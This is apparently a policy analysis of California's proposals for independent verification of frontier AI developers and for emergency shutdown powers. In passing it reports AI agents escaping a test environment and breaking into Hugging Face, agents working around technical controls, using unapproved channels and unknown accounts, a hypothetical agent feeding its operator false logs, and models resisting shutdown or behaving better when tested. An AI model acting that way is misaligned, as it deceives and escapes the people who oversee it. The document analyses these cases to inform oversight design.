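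Under SB 813, GovOps must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the company it assesses. An IVO may accept payment from that company at reasonable market rates, as long as payment does not depend on the findings. The act gives an IVO no powers, such as a right to enter a building, read a document or question an engineer. The office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the act, called it a "voluntary flexible framework".

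The act offers companies little in return for volunteering. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, an audit that followed a standard identified under the act is relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

### Four kinds of checking

People use "verification" for at least four activities, which require different skills and can fail in different ways.

| Activity | What the verifier does | What the verifier can miss |
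|---|---|---|
| Checking documents | Compares a company's filings with its records and test results | Dangers that nobody at the company looked for |
| Auditing compliance | Examines whether the company has the procedures that the law requires and follows them | A dangerous model built by a company that follows weak rules |
| Testing a model | Sets the model dangerous tasks and tries to get around its safeguards | Behaviour that the tests did not provoke, or that appears after an update |
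| Inspecting on site | Works inside the company, with continuing access to staff and unreleased models | Whatever staff keep back, and problems that the inspector has got used to |

Question (b) was about checking documents. Question (a) mixed two approaches, because it would have put IVOs inside the laboratories permanently but had them conduct "periodic audits and evaluations". The order also gave IVOs a part in testing whether a shutdown mechanism works, which is a separate engineering problem.

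A company can pass one kind of check and fail another. Suppose it promises in its safety framework to test for bioweapons knowledge before every release. It runs the test each time and reports the results accurately, so it passes both a document check and a compliance audit. But if any biology student could answer the test questions, the results provide very little evidence about whether the model could help someone make a weapon. Only a verifier who tests the model, or at least examines the design of the company's test, would discover this flaw.

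AB 1405 exempts licensed accountants from some of its reporting and independence rules if they meet certain conditions, because the state's accountancy board already supervises them. The exemption makes sense for compliance audits, but it is not a good reason to let an accounting firm judge whether a model can hack into a bank's systems.

### From regulatory markets to SB 813

The idea of licensed private verifiers draws heavily on "regulatory markets", a proposal by Gillian Hadfield, one of the four advisers, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Under the proposal, the government decides what results it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses private regulators that can achieve them. Companies must buy oversight from one of these regulators but can choose which. The regulators compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government supervises the regulators instead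 of every company directly.

Government agencies struggle to hire people who understand frontier models, and self-regulation leaves companies to assess themselves. Hadfield and Clark's solution tries to address both problems, but its weakness is that private regulators compete for customers. A regulator can attract companies by being efficient or by being lenient, and a company may well prefer the lenient one. The government therefore has to be good at spotting lenient regulators, which takes some of the expertise it lacked.

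SB 813 began as a bill about how long occupational therapists should keep client records. Its first version on AI was fairly close to a regulatory market. The official digests reproduced by CalMatters show that the Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models and withdraw certification from any that fell short of their requirements. If a certified model caused personal injury or property damage, its developer would have had a defence to liability. An amendment reduced that defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut.

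The legal protection gave companies a strong reason to take part, but it also made lenient certification more dangerous, because a company could have chosen and paid the body whose certification protected it from lawsuits. Later amendments removed the protection and replaced the regulatory organisations with independent verification organisations (IVOs).

By July 2026 the bill had become a plan for public standards. The version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed that month would have set up a seven-member commission to write two kinds of standard. A system would have met the "minimum compliance standard" if it satisfied California's legal requirements, and the "advanced safety standard" if it went substantially beyond them. The committee's staff described independent verification organisations (IVOs) as "effectively super-auditors", able to judge a system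 against the advanced standard. The commission would have included two business representatives, a workers' representative, the head of the accountancy board and the Attorney General, but the bill reserved only one seat for an academic who had researched AI safety.

The bill that passed at the end of August no longer included the commission or either standard. GovOps must now consider existing standards when it decides who qualifies as an IVO, but it does not have to write any for AI companies. The law therefore has the licensed private bodies from Hadfield and Clark's design, but not the duty to use them or the target set by the government. Newsom's order raised the possibility of the duty, and the November report added the target.

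### The argument for making it compulsory

The basic case for independent verification is that frontier developers make safety claims that affect everyone, they benefit from making those claims sound good, and hardly anyone can currently check them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that car makers do not grade their own crash tests and drug companies cannot certify their own drugs. But requiring developers to hire a verifier is useful only if the verifier has access, competence, independence and a standard to apply, each of which is open to dispute.

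Compulsion would help most with access. A company can reasonably object that any outsider who handles an unreleased model or an unredacted risk report might leak it. Anthropic has as much to lose from leaks as its competitors, but in June 2026 it proposed detailed terms for access, which the Assembly committee quoted in its analysis. Under those terms, an evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and the company's most capable models, and would get reasonable answers to relevant questions. The evaluator could not copy, keep or disclose confidential information, but would otherwise be mostly free to publish criticism, including of how the company behaved during the review. SB 813 also addresses part of the security problem by requiring GovOps to consider cybersecurity lapses when deciding whether to suspend an IVO.

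When an AI company gives reviewers access voluntarily, it can limit what they examine. In the inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could ask METR and Redwood Research to leave out its safeguards, arguably the subject on which the public most needed an independent answer.

SB 813 might not have prevented this even if the researchers had been IVOs. The act directs GovOps to consider whether an IVO is free from the company's control "in reaching conclusions or making recommendations". A verifier that agrees not to examine a subject can still reach its own conclusions about everything else. A compulsory scheme would have to let the verifier set the scope of its own work, or at least require it to publish every restriction the company imposed.

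The doubts about competence are harder to answer. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, named the difficulty of auditing a general-purpose technology as one of the problems California faced. An inspector can test a car's brakes against a limited number of situations, but nobody can list everything people will ask a frontier model to do. Any set of tests is therefore a sample that may miss the dangerous request. MLex (2026) reported a related complaint from BSA, a software trade group, that California was creating an auditing regime before the infrastructure to support one existed.

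Supporters can reply that the infrastructure won't appear until somebody has to pay for it. A legal duty would give auditing firms predictable income and a reason to train staff. There is already some interest in the work. Johnson reported that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators had signed a letter in September calling for standards for independent evaluators. But that interest doesn't mean there are enough auditors to staff an audit at every large frontier developer, so the reply is stronger for a duty that begins in several years than for one that begins in 2027.

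The Hugging Face inquiry is also the best available evidence of what competent work costs. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that METR's investigation used about $400,000 in credits for running an AI model, which OpenAI provided for free. The model came from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack.

For a company at SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million, $400,000 is 0.08 per cent of a year's revenue, so cost is a weak objection to auditing companies of that size. It is a large bill for a nonprofit, though, and it covered only the computing for one incident. The choice of model is more troubling. An AI system can read far more records than a team of people can, but a model related to the attacker may share its blind spots and might be less likely to report its misconduct. Stan's report shows that the investigators relied on the company under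 investigation for one of their main tools, and SB 813 requires GovOps to consider whether an IVO has any "operational" dependence of that kind. The report is not evidence that the choice of model distorted METR's findings.

The most useful evidence on auditors' independence is testimony to the state Senate by Rif Saurous of METR. Saurous described "soft pressure" on auditors to stay on good terms with AI companies "so that they want to continue to work with us", as quoted by Lost Coast Outpost. Saurous had no obvious reason to exaggerate, because the admission reflects badly on METR's own position. The testimony is evidence of an incentive, not of a softened report, but such incentives are difficult to see from outside because an auditor can drop an awkward question without telling anyone it considered asking.

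Financial audits can be useful to investors even though companies choose and pay their auditors, but this comparison supports regulation more than it supports leaving things alone. Financial auditors work to established accounting rules, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that an independent board with government oversight accredits those who audit public companies. AI auditors will have only the beginnings of such a system when AB 1405 takes full effect. They also have very few potential clients, so a firm that loses one large frontier developer could lose a good part of its business.

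An expert whom CIO Dive interviewed about the two new laws said that safety auditing works best with a standard or a defined set of expectations. BSA's David London argued that AI standards are still developing nationally and internationally and that a separate California regime would add "fragmentation". His concern is reasonable, since a company operating in several states could face incompatible audits of the same model.

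Before the standards are ready, a verifier can still usefully check whether a company followed its own safety framework. California could probably make this part of the proposal compulsory soonest. But compulsory checks would give companies another reason to keep their promises vague, which could make the frameworks worse. A minimum standard that the company did not write would limit this effect.

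### What GovOps recommended

Judging by the governor's summary and Khari Johnson's account for CalMatters, the November report addressed all four problems. The summary says that outsiders should test and verify the safety of companies' models at every stage, from training to deployment. Johnson lists more specific proposals on licensing, assigning and funding auditors.

Starting verification during training is a substantial change from SB 53, which requires a transparency report when a company deploys a model. Companies use their models internally before that. OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test, so a verifier who arrived just before a public release could have come too late. But a model keeps changing during training, so a test result may be out of date within weeks, and a company will not want to pause an expensive training run while an outsider finishes an assessment.

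It would also go beyond SB 813, whose minimum criteria for IVOs concern their ability to assess a model "in operation". An organisation could meet them without having examined a training run. GovOps can add criteria before its deadline of 1 May 2027, and it should do so if it expects the Legislature to adopt its recommendation.

GovOps also recommended that the state license IVOs and be able to revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or technical expertise. SB 813 already covers much of this. It requires GovOps to write procedures for suspending or terminating an IVO's designation, and the grounds to consider include conflicts of interest, misrepresentations in audit reports and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's competence. Companies don't currently have to use an IVO, so one that loses its designation can keep testing models for any company that still wants it. If the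 law required companies to use a licensed IVO, one that lost its licence could no longer do this work.

Revocation is a poor remedy for an auditor that is slightly too accommodating, though it is a good one for an auditor that lies. GovOps would need evidence to revoke a licence, and would usually have to repeat part of the audit to get it. A state agency that struggles to hire frontier-model experts could not do that often. Revocation would also be awkward while there are few IVOs, since GovOps might have to choose between tolerating a mediocre one and leaving a company with no verifier.

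A more ambitious proposal addresses the pressure that Saurous described. According to Lost Coast Outpost's copy of Johnson's story, GovOps said California should "consider" having state officials assign evaluations to auditors, instead of letting AI companies hire them. A company could then no longer reward a friendly auditor with next year's contract or punish a critical one by hiring someone else. The Legislature would have to decide whether to adopt the idea.

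The Federation of American Scientists had published a similar plan for the federal government on 28 September, while GovOps was working on its own report. The federation proposed a clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opted in, and assign audits as a neutral intermediary. Europe has given public authorities more say in who is chosen. Stan noted that Europe had appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026.

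If the state assigned IVOs to companies, officials would need to know which IVO is good at biology and which at cybersecurity, and a company might get a verifier that has never seen its systems before. An official could also send the harshest auditor to a company that had annoyed the governor, or the gentlest to a donor. Random assignment among qualified IVOs would largely remove that political risk, but it needs enough qualified IVOs to choose from. State assignment also wouldn't solve the problem of access, because a company can be just as unhelpful to an auditor the state has sent, and perhaps more so.

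Johnson reports that GovOps also recommended a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. The proceeds would go to CalCompute, a public cloud-computing project meant to widen access to AI. Governor-elect Becerra supported funding CalCompute during his campaign.

A charge on audit fees makes audits more expensive, which gives companies a reason to buy as little auditing as the law allows. This matters less if the state fixes how much auditing each company needs. The revenue would probably be modest too. At a rate of 10 per cent, for example, companies would have to spend $100 million a year on auditors to raise $10 million. The $400,000 in free OpenAI credits that METR used might have raised nothing, because credits are not a fee. A charge on the companies' revenue or computing power would raise money without discouraging audits.

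A better argument for linking the two is that public computing power could make outside researchers less reliant on gifts from the companies they study. It would help them analyse records and test models that anyone can download, but it would not let them run a closed frontier model, which stays on computers its developer controls.

### Who sets the standard

The most important change between the order and the November report is in who decides the standards. Under the order, companies' filings would be verified under standards "determined to be adequate by an independent verification organization". According to the Governor's summary of the report, "the state, not companies themselves," should set baseline standards.

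The order's version would have given IVOs a great deal of power. If companies could choose their IVO, they could also choose among standards, and an IVO with a lenient standard would have had an advantage in the market. Licensing could not easily have fixed this, because an IVO that sincerely preferred a weak standard would not have broken any rule.

A state baseline removes that form of competition. Two IVOs could still differ over the evidence, but they would have to start from the same requirements, and GovOps could measure their work against those requirements. According to Johnson, California's standards would cover safety, security and transparency and would refer to national and international standards, which partly addresses BSA's complaint about fragmentation.

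The 2025 expert report's "trust but verify" approach, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, relies on companies to design their own risk management because they hold much of the technical expertise. State standards would rely on them less, and a poor standard could do harm. If California required a particular test and the test went out of date, companies might keep running it because the law required it, and auditors might keep passing them. A standard that describes the result to achieve, and lets the company and the IVO choose the test, would stay useful for longer. It would also be closer to what Hadfield and Clark had in mind.

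GovOps was asking legislators to reopen a question they had settled less than three months before the November report came out, when they dropped the standards commission from SB 813. Neither the governor's list of recommendations nor Johnson's names a body to write the standards. GovOps is the obvious candidate, but it already has to set up the IVO scheme and the register of auditors.

The governor's release also leaves unclear which companies the standards would bind. It promises "baseline standards for all AI developers" and says that "all AI companies must follow" them. Taken literally, this includes a three-person start-up that adapts a small model to sort recipes. Elsewhere, the release describes the plan as independent oversight of "powerful AI models", which suggests a narrower target, at least for the testing.

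GovOps may have wanted standards to reach beyond the large frontier developers in question (a), while keeping the heaviest checks for the most capable models. It makes sense to go beyond large developers because SB 53 measures size by last year's revenue, and a well-funded company can train a frontier model before it has much revenue. There is no comparable reason to send verifiers to the recipe start-up. A bill will need to define the companies it covers more precisely than "all AI companies".

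### Whether verifiers would work on site

On-site verifiers were the first item on Newsom's list of questions, but the accounts of the answers do not clearly mention them. The governor's three-point summary of the recommendations calls for independent verification at every stage without specifying where the verifiers would work. Johnson's longer list does not mention placing them inside companies either. The release's headings include "mandatory ongoing third-party oversight", which could mean a permanent office inside the company or a series of visits and remote tests.

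Washenko (2026) reported on 7 December that a new bill, the Assure Act, would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies. It would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models. Legislators therefore took up something close to question (a), whatever GovOps had concluded about it.

An on-site inspector can learn things that nobody writes down. Engineers may mention a worrying result over lunch, or the inspector may notice that the safety team has stopped attending launch meetings. An inspector who already knows the systems also saves time when something goes wrong. In the Hugging Face case, an on-site inspector with the right to see the logs would have had a fair chance of hearing about the irregular activity when OpenAI first noticed it.

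The same closeness can weaken an inspector's independence. Inspectors who spend every day with a company's staff tend to see problems as the staff do, and they may hope for a better-paid job at the company. AB 1405 bans job talks only while the auditor is taking part in an audit, which is weak protection against a gradual loss of independence. Rotating the inspectors every year or two would help, but it would sacrifice some of the knowledge that makes it worth having them on site. Barring them from working for the company for a year after they leave, as the earlier version of AB 1405 did, would have a smaller downside.

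### One safety claim, checked three ways

Suppose a company announces that its new model never escaped from a closed test environment in 200 attempts, and that its escape rate is therefore below the company's safety limit of 1 per cent. Suppose also that the model escaped four times in 100 earlier attempts, but the company discarded those results because it blamed a fault in the environment.

The claim leaves out the discarded attempts. With them included, the model escaped 4 times in 300, or 1.3 per cent, which is over the limit. Even 200 attempts with no escapes would be too few to support the claim, because a model that escapes exactly 1 per cent of the time has about a 13 per cent chance (0.99^200) of getting through them without escaping. To rule out a rate of 1 per cent or more with the usual 95 per cent confidence, the company would need about 300 attempts with no escapes.

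An auditor hired by the company works under a contract that the company helped write. If the contract is to confirm the published figures, the auditor looks up the 200 attempts, finds no escapes and truthfully signs off, perhaps without ever learning about the other 100 attempts. A good auditor would point out that 200 attempts are too few, but that comment would go into a report for the company, and SB 53 does not require the company to publish it.

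A licensed IVO should do better, because it has had to show GovOps that it understands how to measure risk. It should spot the statistical problem and ask whether there were other attempts, and it could run some of its own. If it covered up what it found, it could lose its licence. But the company still chose the IVO. Under the order's wording, the IVO would also have a say in whether a standard that let companies discard faulty runs was adequate. One IVO might accept the company's explanation and another might reject it, and the company could hire the more sympathetic one next year. A state standard requiring companies to report every attempt, and to give reasons for excluding any, would give both IVOs the same rule to apply.

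An IVO assigned by the state would apply the same standard and run the same tests, but it would have less to fear from a bad result because the company could not replace it. It would be the most likely of the three to report the 1.3 per cent figure and let the company argue publicly that the environment was faulty. The company might be right, in which case the proper response is to repair the environment and make another 300 attempts.

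Even this IVO would need a legal right to the complete test records, since a company has little reason to volunteer embarrassing ones to a verifier it did not choose. All three verifiers could also misjudge a model that recognises when it is being tested and behaves better then than it would elsewhere. To detect this, someone would have to keep monitoring the model after the test.

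## Shutting down a frontier model in an emergency

Question (c) in Newsom's order was about requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, an idea AI companies were also discussing. Hall reported in the *Scientific American* article *What even is an AI kill switch?* that Jack Clark of Anthropic had suggested mandatory kill switches earlier the same week.

The term comes from machinery. Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI told Hall that one big switch can stop every machine in a factory. A frontier model is harder to switch off because it is essentially a large file of numbers, and different companies can run many copies at once in different buildings. GovOps therefore had to work out what the switch would turn off before judging whether one was feasible.

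### Five meanings of "kill switch"

A training run is the easiest thing for a developer to stop. The developer controls the run and saves its progress regularly, so stopping loses little work. But stopping a run doesn't affect versions of the model already in use, and the developer can resume training at any time.

A company can also stop serving a model, which is probably what most people imagine a shutdown to be. The company rejects its customers' requests, but its own staff can still use the model. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from an internal test, so cutting off every ChatGPT user would not have stopped them.

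If only one agent is misbehaving, its operator can stop it and revoke its credentials, the passwords and digital keys it uses to get into other systems. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) described a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that does this. An operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but operators can't revoke credentials they don't know about. Agents have already acquired and used accounts unknown to their operators, according to *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University paper on whether the authorities could stop an AI system by cutting its electricity.

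The broadest technical switch would disable every copy that the developer controls, including the copies its staff use and any modified versions.

"Kill switch" can also mean an official's legal power to order a company to do one of these things. Someone with technical control still has to carry out the order. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls that person or company the "intervention owner" and notes that it may not be the model's developer.

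The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill from July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to have the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). The bill would also give the Secretary of Homeland Security the legal authority to order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Throttling is a useful addition because a slower model may do less harm while still giving users some service.

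### Two earlier definitions

SB 1047 used the broad technical meaning. The bill would have required a developer to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before training a covered model. It defined a full shutdown as stopping the model's training and the operation of the model and all its modified versions, as long as the developer controlled them. The developer would have had to describe in its safety protocol when it would order a full shutdown, and to consider whether one might disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies that rent out very large computing clusters would also have needed a way to shut down a customer's resources.

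Limiting the duty to models under the developer's control made it achievable, since no company can switch off a copy that someone else has downloaded, but also excluded the copies that would be hardest to stop. The developer would have decided when to shut a model down. The Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction, but the bill gave no official the power to order an emergency shutdown directly.

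Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act deals more with the people using a system. It applies to systems that the act classes as high-risk, such as those used for hiring or running critical infrastructure. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can bring them to a halt in a safe state, using a "stop" button or a similar procedure. If a hospital pressed the button, its system would stop, but the underlying model would keep running for everyone else.

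The European rule would be little help against an escaped agent, because its overseers may not know it has escaped. But California could usefully borrow the rule's idea of a safe state, since an agent helping to run a water plant should not stop halfway through changing the valve settings.

### Where a switch would stop working

The effect of a shutdown switch depends on where the model is running and who relies on it. The times below are rough estimates and don't include the time it takes to notice the problem.

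| Case | Who could act | How fast | What would keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies on a cloud partner's computers | The developer, if it kept control of them; otherwise the customer or the cloud company | Minutes to hours with cooperation, days with a court order | Copies that customers run under private licences |
| Stolen weights | Whoever operates the computers the thief is using | Days or longer, and possibly never | Every stolen copy that nobody has found |
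| Openly released weights | Each person or company running a copy | No realistic time for all copies | Almost everything |
| Agents on customers' machines | The developer, if the agent relies on its servers; otherwise the customer | Minutes | Programs the agent has started and accounts it has opened |
| Hospitals and utilities that depend on the model | The developer | Minutes | Only what staff can do without the model |

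Colgan and colleagues illustrate the cloud problem with a hypothetical case. A mid-sized firm licenses a closed frontier model, adapts it into an agent for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented data-centre space. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and gives the firm false logs so that nothing looks wrong. The developer's licence governs what the firm may build, but gives the developer no control over the agent or the computers it runs on. SB 1047's full shutdown would not have covered this agent. The firm could stop the agent but does not know that it should, and the data-centre operator might refuse to cut off a paying customer without a court order.

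A stolen model is harder to shut down, because the developer has no connection to the thief's copy. Running a model also takes much less computing power than training it, so a thief could use a smaller and less conspicuous site. One possible answer is to build an off switch into the chips. Axios recalled a 2024 proposal by the Center for New American Security for AI chips that would not run without a valid licence. Nitzberg suggested to Hall that each chip could need a message from the authorities every minute to keep operating.

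A chip of this kind could stop a stolen model without anyone having to find the thief. But it wouldn't affect chips already in use, which a thief could buy. A fault in the system sending the messages could also shut off the chips of thousands of law-abiding users at once.

A developer that releases a model's weights openly can no longer shut the model down. It can remove the download from its website, but people who already have the file can keep running and sharing it. A state worried about such a model would need to act before the release, through safety standards and testing.

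A developer can often stop an agent running on a customer's machine, because the model that makes the agent's decisions may run on the developer's own servers. If the developer refuses the agent's requests, the agent can no longer plan its next step. However, a program that the agent has already planted on someone else's computer can keep copying files. Cleaning up may therefore take much longer than stopping the agent, and the developer may need help from customers and victims.

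An emergency shutdown could itself cause harm at a hospital or utility that uses the model. Hospital staff who use it to draft letters to patients can write the letters themselves for a few days. But if a utility relies on the model to balance its network, a sudden stop could cause the kind of harm that the shutdown was supposed to prevent. The danger depends mostly on whether the utility has kept a manual alternative and practised using it.

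Colgan and colleagues found that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut a data centre's electricity fast enough in an emergency. Data centres also have backup power, which kept them running in two recent events after they lost their grid connection. If nobody acts voluntarily, the realistic route is through the courts. Colgan and colleagues also warn that some agents seem able to move to almost any device. Cutting the power would probably fail against an agent that could set itself up elsewhere before anyone found it and issued an order.

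### How quickly companies can stop a model

The best evidence on how quickly a developer can shut down a frontier model comes from a dispute over export controls. On 12 June 2026, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company disabled both models late that evening, less than seven hours after receiving the letter (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

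Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic had shut off both models for all customers to make sure it complied. The government had not asked it to cut off Americans. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, attributed the full shutdown to Anthropic's inability to comply "surgically". A shutdown can be only as narrow as the company's controls allow, so it matters whether a developer can turn off access for one group of users or one kind of task.

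A developer that wants to obey can stop serving a model the same day. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that a local cutoff was "probably technically trivial" and a global one almost impossible. He thought local measures could be enough for the incidents so far. The June episode supports his view of local cutoffs. It is much weaker evidence about catching an escaped agent, because Anthropic knew exactly which service to turn off and nothing was trying to avoid the shutdown.

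A company can have a working shutdown switch and not use it because it does not understand what it is seeing. Companies have been slow to notice trouble. Some of the hacks that prompted Newsom's order went undetected for months, and OpenAI had noticed irregular activity weeks before the period it let outsiders examine. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) quotes an August statement in which OpenAI described its agents as able to "work around technical controls" and "collaborate through unapproved channels".

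Suppose a company takes two weeks to discover that an agent has escaped, three hours to agree on what to do, and ten minutes to shut the agent down. Cutting the shutdown to one minute would shorten the incident by less than 0.1 per cent, while discovering the escape a day earlier would shorten it by about 7 per cent. A law that required faster shutdown without better monitoring would therefore do little to shorten incidents like those of 2026.

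In tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so a shutdown switch should work even if the model interferes.

Companies may also be reluctant to use a shutdown switch. Vermeer told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned", because a shutdown has operational costs and helps competitors. After its own incidents, Anthropic temporarily stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused some internal testing, according to *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*, a post on the blog of the compliance vendor Captain Compliance. But pausing tests after the event is a much smaller sacrifice than withdrawing a popular product on incomplete evidence.

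### What developers would have to demonstrate

Under the November report's answer to question (c), companies would need "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models, according to the Governor of California, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Johnson writes in Lost Coast Outpost that developers of large AI systems would also have to demonstrate that they can shut models down in an emergency.

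Newsweek reported that the November report describes several layers of intervention rather than a simple on-off switch. This is sensible, since one rogue agent should be handled differently from a model that is dangerous everywhere. A company might start by revoking the agent's credentials, then suspend the account running it, and withdraw the whole model only if those steps fail.

A good protocol would answer most of the practical questions before an emergency. Feldgoise and colleagues list the main ones: where the incident is coming from, which mechanism would stop it with the least disruption, who owns that mechanism and how to contact them, and how to check that it worked. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer in a kill switch system."

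"Verified" could mean that an IVO has read the protocol, or that it has watched the company carry it out. Only a drill would provide much evidence that the protocol works. An IVO could choose a date without telling the engineers on duty, release a harmless test agent with several sets of credentials, and time how long the company takes to notice and stop it. It could then look for copies that survived. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary for risk managers, recommends that organisations also record which downstream services stop when the model does.

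The drills would need to be fairly frequent, because a company's systems change with each release and new cloud contract. They could still be cheap, because a developer can test most of the procedure on a copy of the model that serves no customers and rehearse a general shutdown on paper.

Parag Amin, a lawyer interviewed by Newsweek, compared mandatory kill switches to the fire extinguishers that businesses have to keep. The comparison suits the containment protocols well, because the company would own the equipment and normally use it itself. The state's new power is more like a fire marshal's power to order everyone out of a building.

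### When the state could step in

Accounts differ on what would trigger this power. In the Governor of California's summary, an emergency is enough. Johnson's article in Lost Coast Outpost opens more broadly, saying state officials could shut down systems "they deem dangerous", but later says the power would apply when companies refuse to contain systems that go awry. The headline refers to halting dangerous "releases", which suggests a power to block new products, but neither the body of the article nor the governor's summary describes the shutdown power that way.

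The accounts are compatible if the state may order a shutdown only in an emergency that the company has refused to deal with. This limit would also make the law better, because the developer usually knows more than the state about how to stop its model with the least damage.

A rule that let the state act only if a company refused would leave gaps, however. A company might try and fail to contain an agent, or insist there is no emergency because its logs look normal. Officials might be unable to reach anyone at two in the morning. A bill could cover these cases by letting the state act if the company has not contained the danger within a short fixed time, such as an hour, whatever the reason.

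"Emergency" also needs a definition. SB 53's concept of catastrophic risk is one candidate. Its threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage would prevent a shutdown over an offensive chatbot, but it might also have excluded the Hugging Face break-in. A trigger based on loss of control would have covered the break-in, but it would probably also cover many harmless escapes from test environments.

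How sure officials should be of the danger before shutting down a model depends partly on how well the switch works. Suppose a model may be about to cause $1 billion in damage, and a day-long shutdown would have a 50 per cent chance of preventing it but would cost users $50 million. Counting only the money, the shutdown is worthwhile if the chance of the damage is above 10 per cent, since half of 10 per cent of $1 billion is $50 million. If the shutdown would work only one time in ten, the chance of the damage would have to be above 50 per cent. Testing the switch beforehand therefore lets officials act on weaker evidence.

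Neither the governor's three-point summary nor Johnson's list of recommendations specifies the official who would decide on a shutdown, a standard of evidence, a time limit or a right of appeal, so the Legislature will have to settle these matters. A month earlier, Frazier (2026) had complained in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers' proposals for kill switches left them dangerously unclear.

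Cal OES is a plausible choice to make the decision, because it manages emergencies and already receives the companies' confidential incident reports, but it would need quick access to people who understand frontier models. The Attorney General would be an awkward choice. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in in the week the recommendations came out, and a company could reasonably doubt that its opponent in court would judge an emergency impartially. The governor is accountable to voters but is the official most exposed to political pressure.

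The federal bill's requirement to consult two other officials would be a modest safeguard against one person's mistake, but a weaker one against political misuse, since all three officials serve the same president. California could instead require written advice from an IVO or a technical panel that does not answer to the governor, with an exception if waiting would lead to deaths.

Deciding when a judge should review the shutdown is harder. Requiring a court order first would protect companies from a rash official, but the delay could make the order useless. The state could instead act first and then have to justify the shutdown to a judge within, say, three days, or the order would expire automatically. If the state was wrong, the company would still lose three days' business, a much smaller cost than Anthropic bore in June.

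### The case against a state shutdown power

Anthropic's customers went without Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for about nineteen days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick rescinded the order on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, and the company said it would restore access the next day, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. The episode partly tested a government's power to shut down a model, and it gives critics of California's proposal many of their best arguments.

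The government may have been wrong about the danger. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, quotes a cybersecurity researcher who reviewed the findings behind the order and thought they showed people asking the model questions that ordinary defenders would ask. The institute asked whether the government now had a kill switch it could use whenever someone reported a vulnerability. All software has vulnerabilities, so such a power could let the government close any AI company at almost any time. Rozenshtein found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

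Advocates can reply that an unnecessary shutdown is reversible and a catastrophe may not be. This argument supports a short shutdown order with an early review, because it justifies acting quickly on uncertain evidence but gives little reason to keep a model off for weeks while officials work out whether the shutdown was necessary.

The June order was harder to check because the government did not publish the letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted, and outsiders had to rely largely on Anthropic's description. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called export control the "least answerable" instrument the administration had. The writer had supported previous attempts at reviewable AI oversight, so the criticism is more persuasive than it would be from an opponent of all regulation.

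A governor could misuse a similar power to punish a company that had criticised the state, or to look decisive before an election. A bill without safeguards against this would repeat the worst part of the federal episode. California could reduce the risk by requiring officials to publish each order and its reasons, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. A law written for AI emergencies could include such rules from the start, which would be better than adapting a power meant for something else.

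Of the objections to an emergency shutdown, the containment protocols do most to address the harm to users. CEPA pointed out that the June order came with no warning or transition period, and that it hurt cyber defenders although its purpose was to prevent cyberattacks. The Commerce Department authorised release of the models to specific trusted partners, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), so exceptions are possible, at least when there is time to arrange them. A developer could maintain a list of hospitals, utilities and security teams that would keep limited access during a shutdown, unless the model was dangerous in their hands too.

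A criminal or a hostile government might also use a mandatory kill switch to turn off a model that many people need. An opinion piece on the news site CyberScoop compared the federal bill to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with guaranteed government access. The next year, researchers found a flaw that let others exploit it. The analogy is limited, according to the piece, because the Clipper Chip put private messages at risk and a kill switch would not.

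This objection is strong against a button in a government office connected directly to the companies' servers, or a signal that every chip must receive. It is weaker against a legal order to the company, whose engineers would use controls they need anyway. Someone could still forge an order, so the company should confirm through a separate channel that any order is real. Judging by the governor's summary, California is proposing a legal order, and the Legislature should keep it that way.

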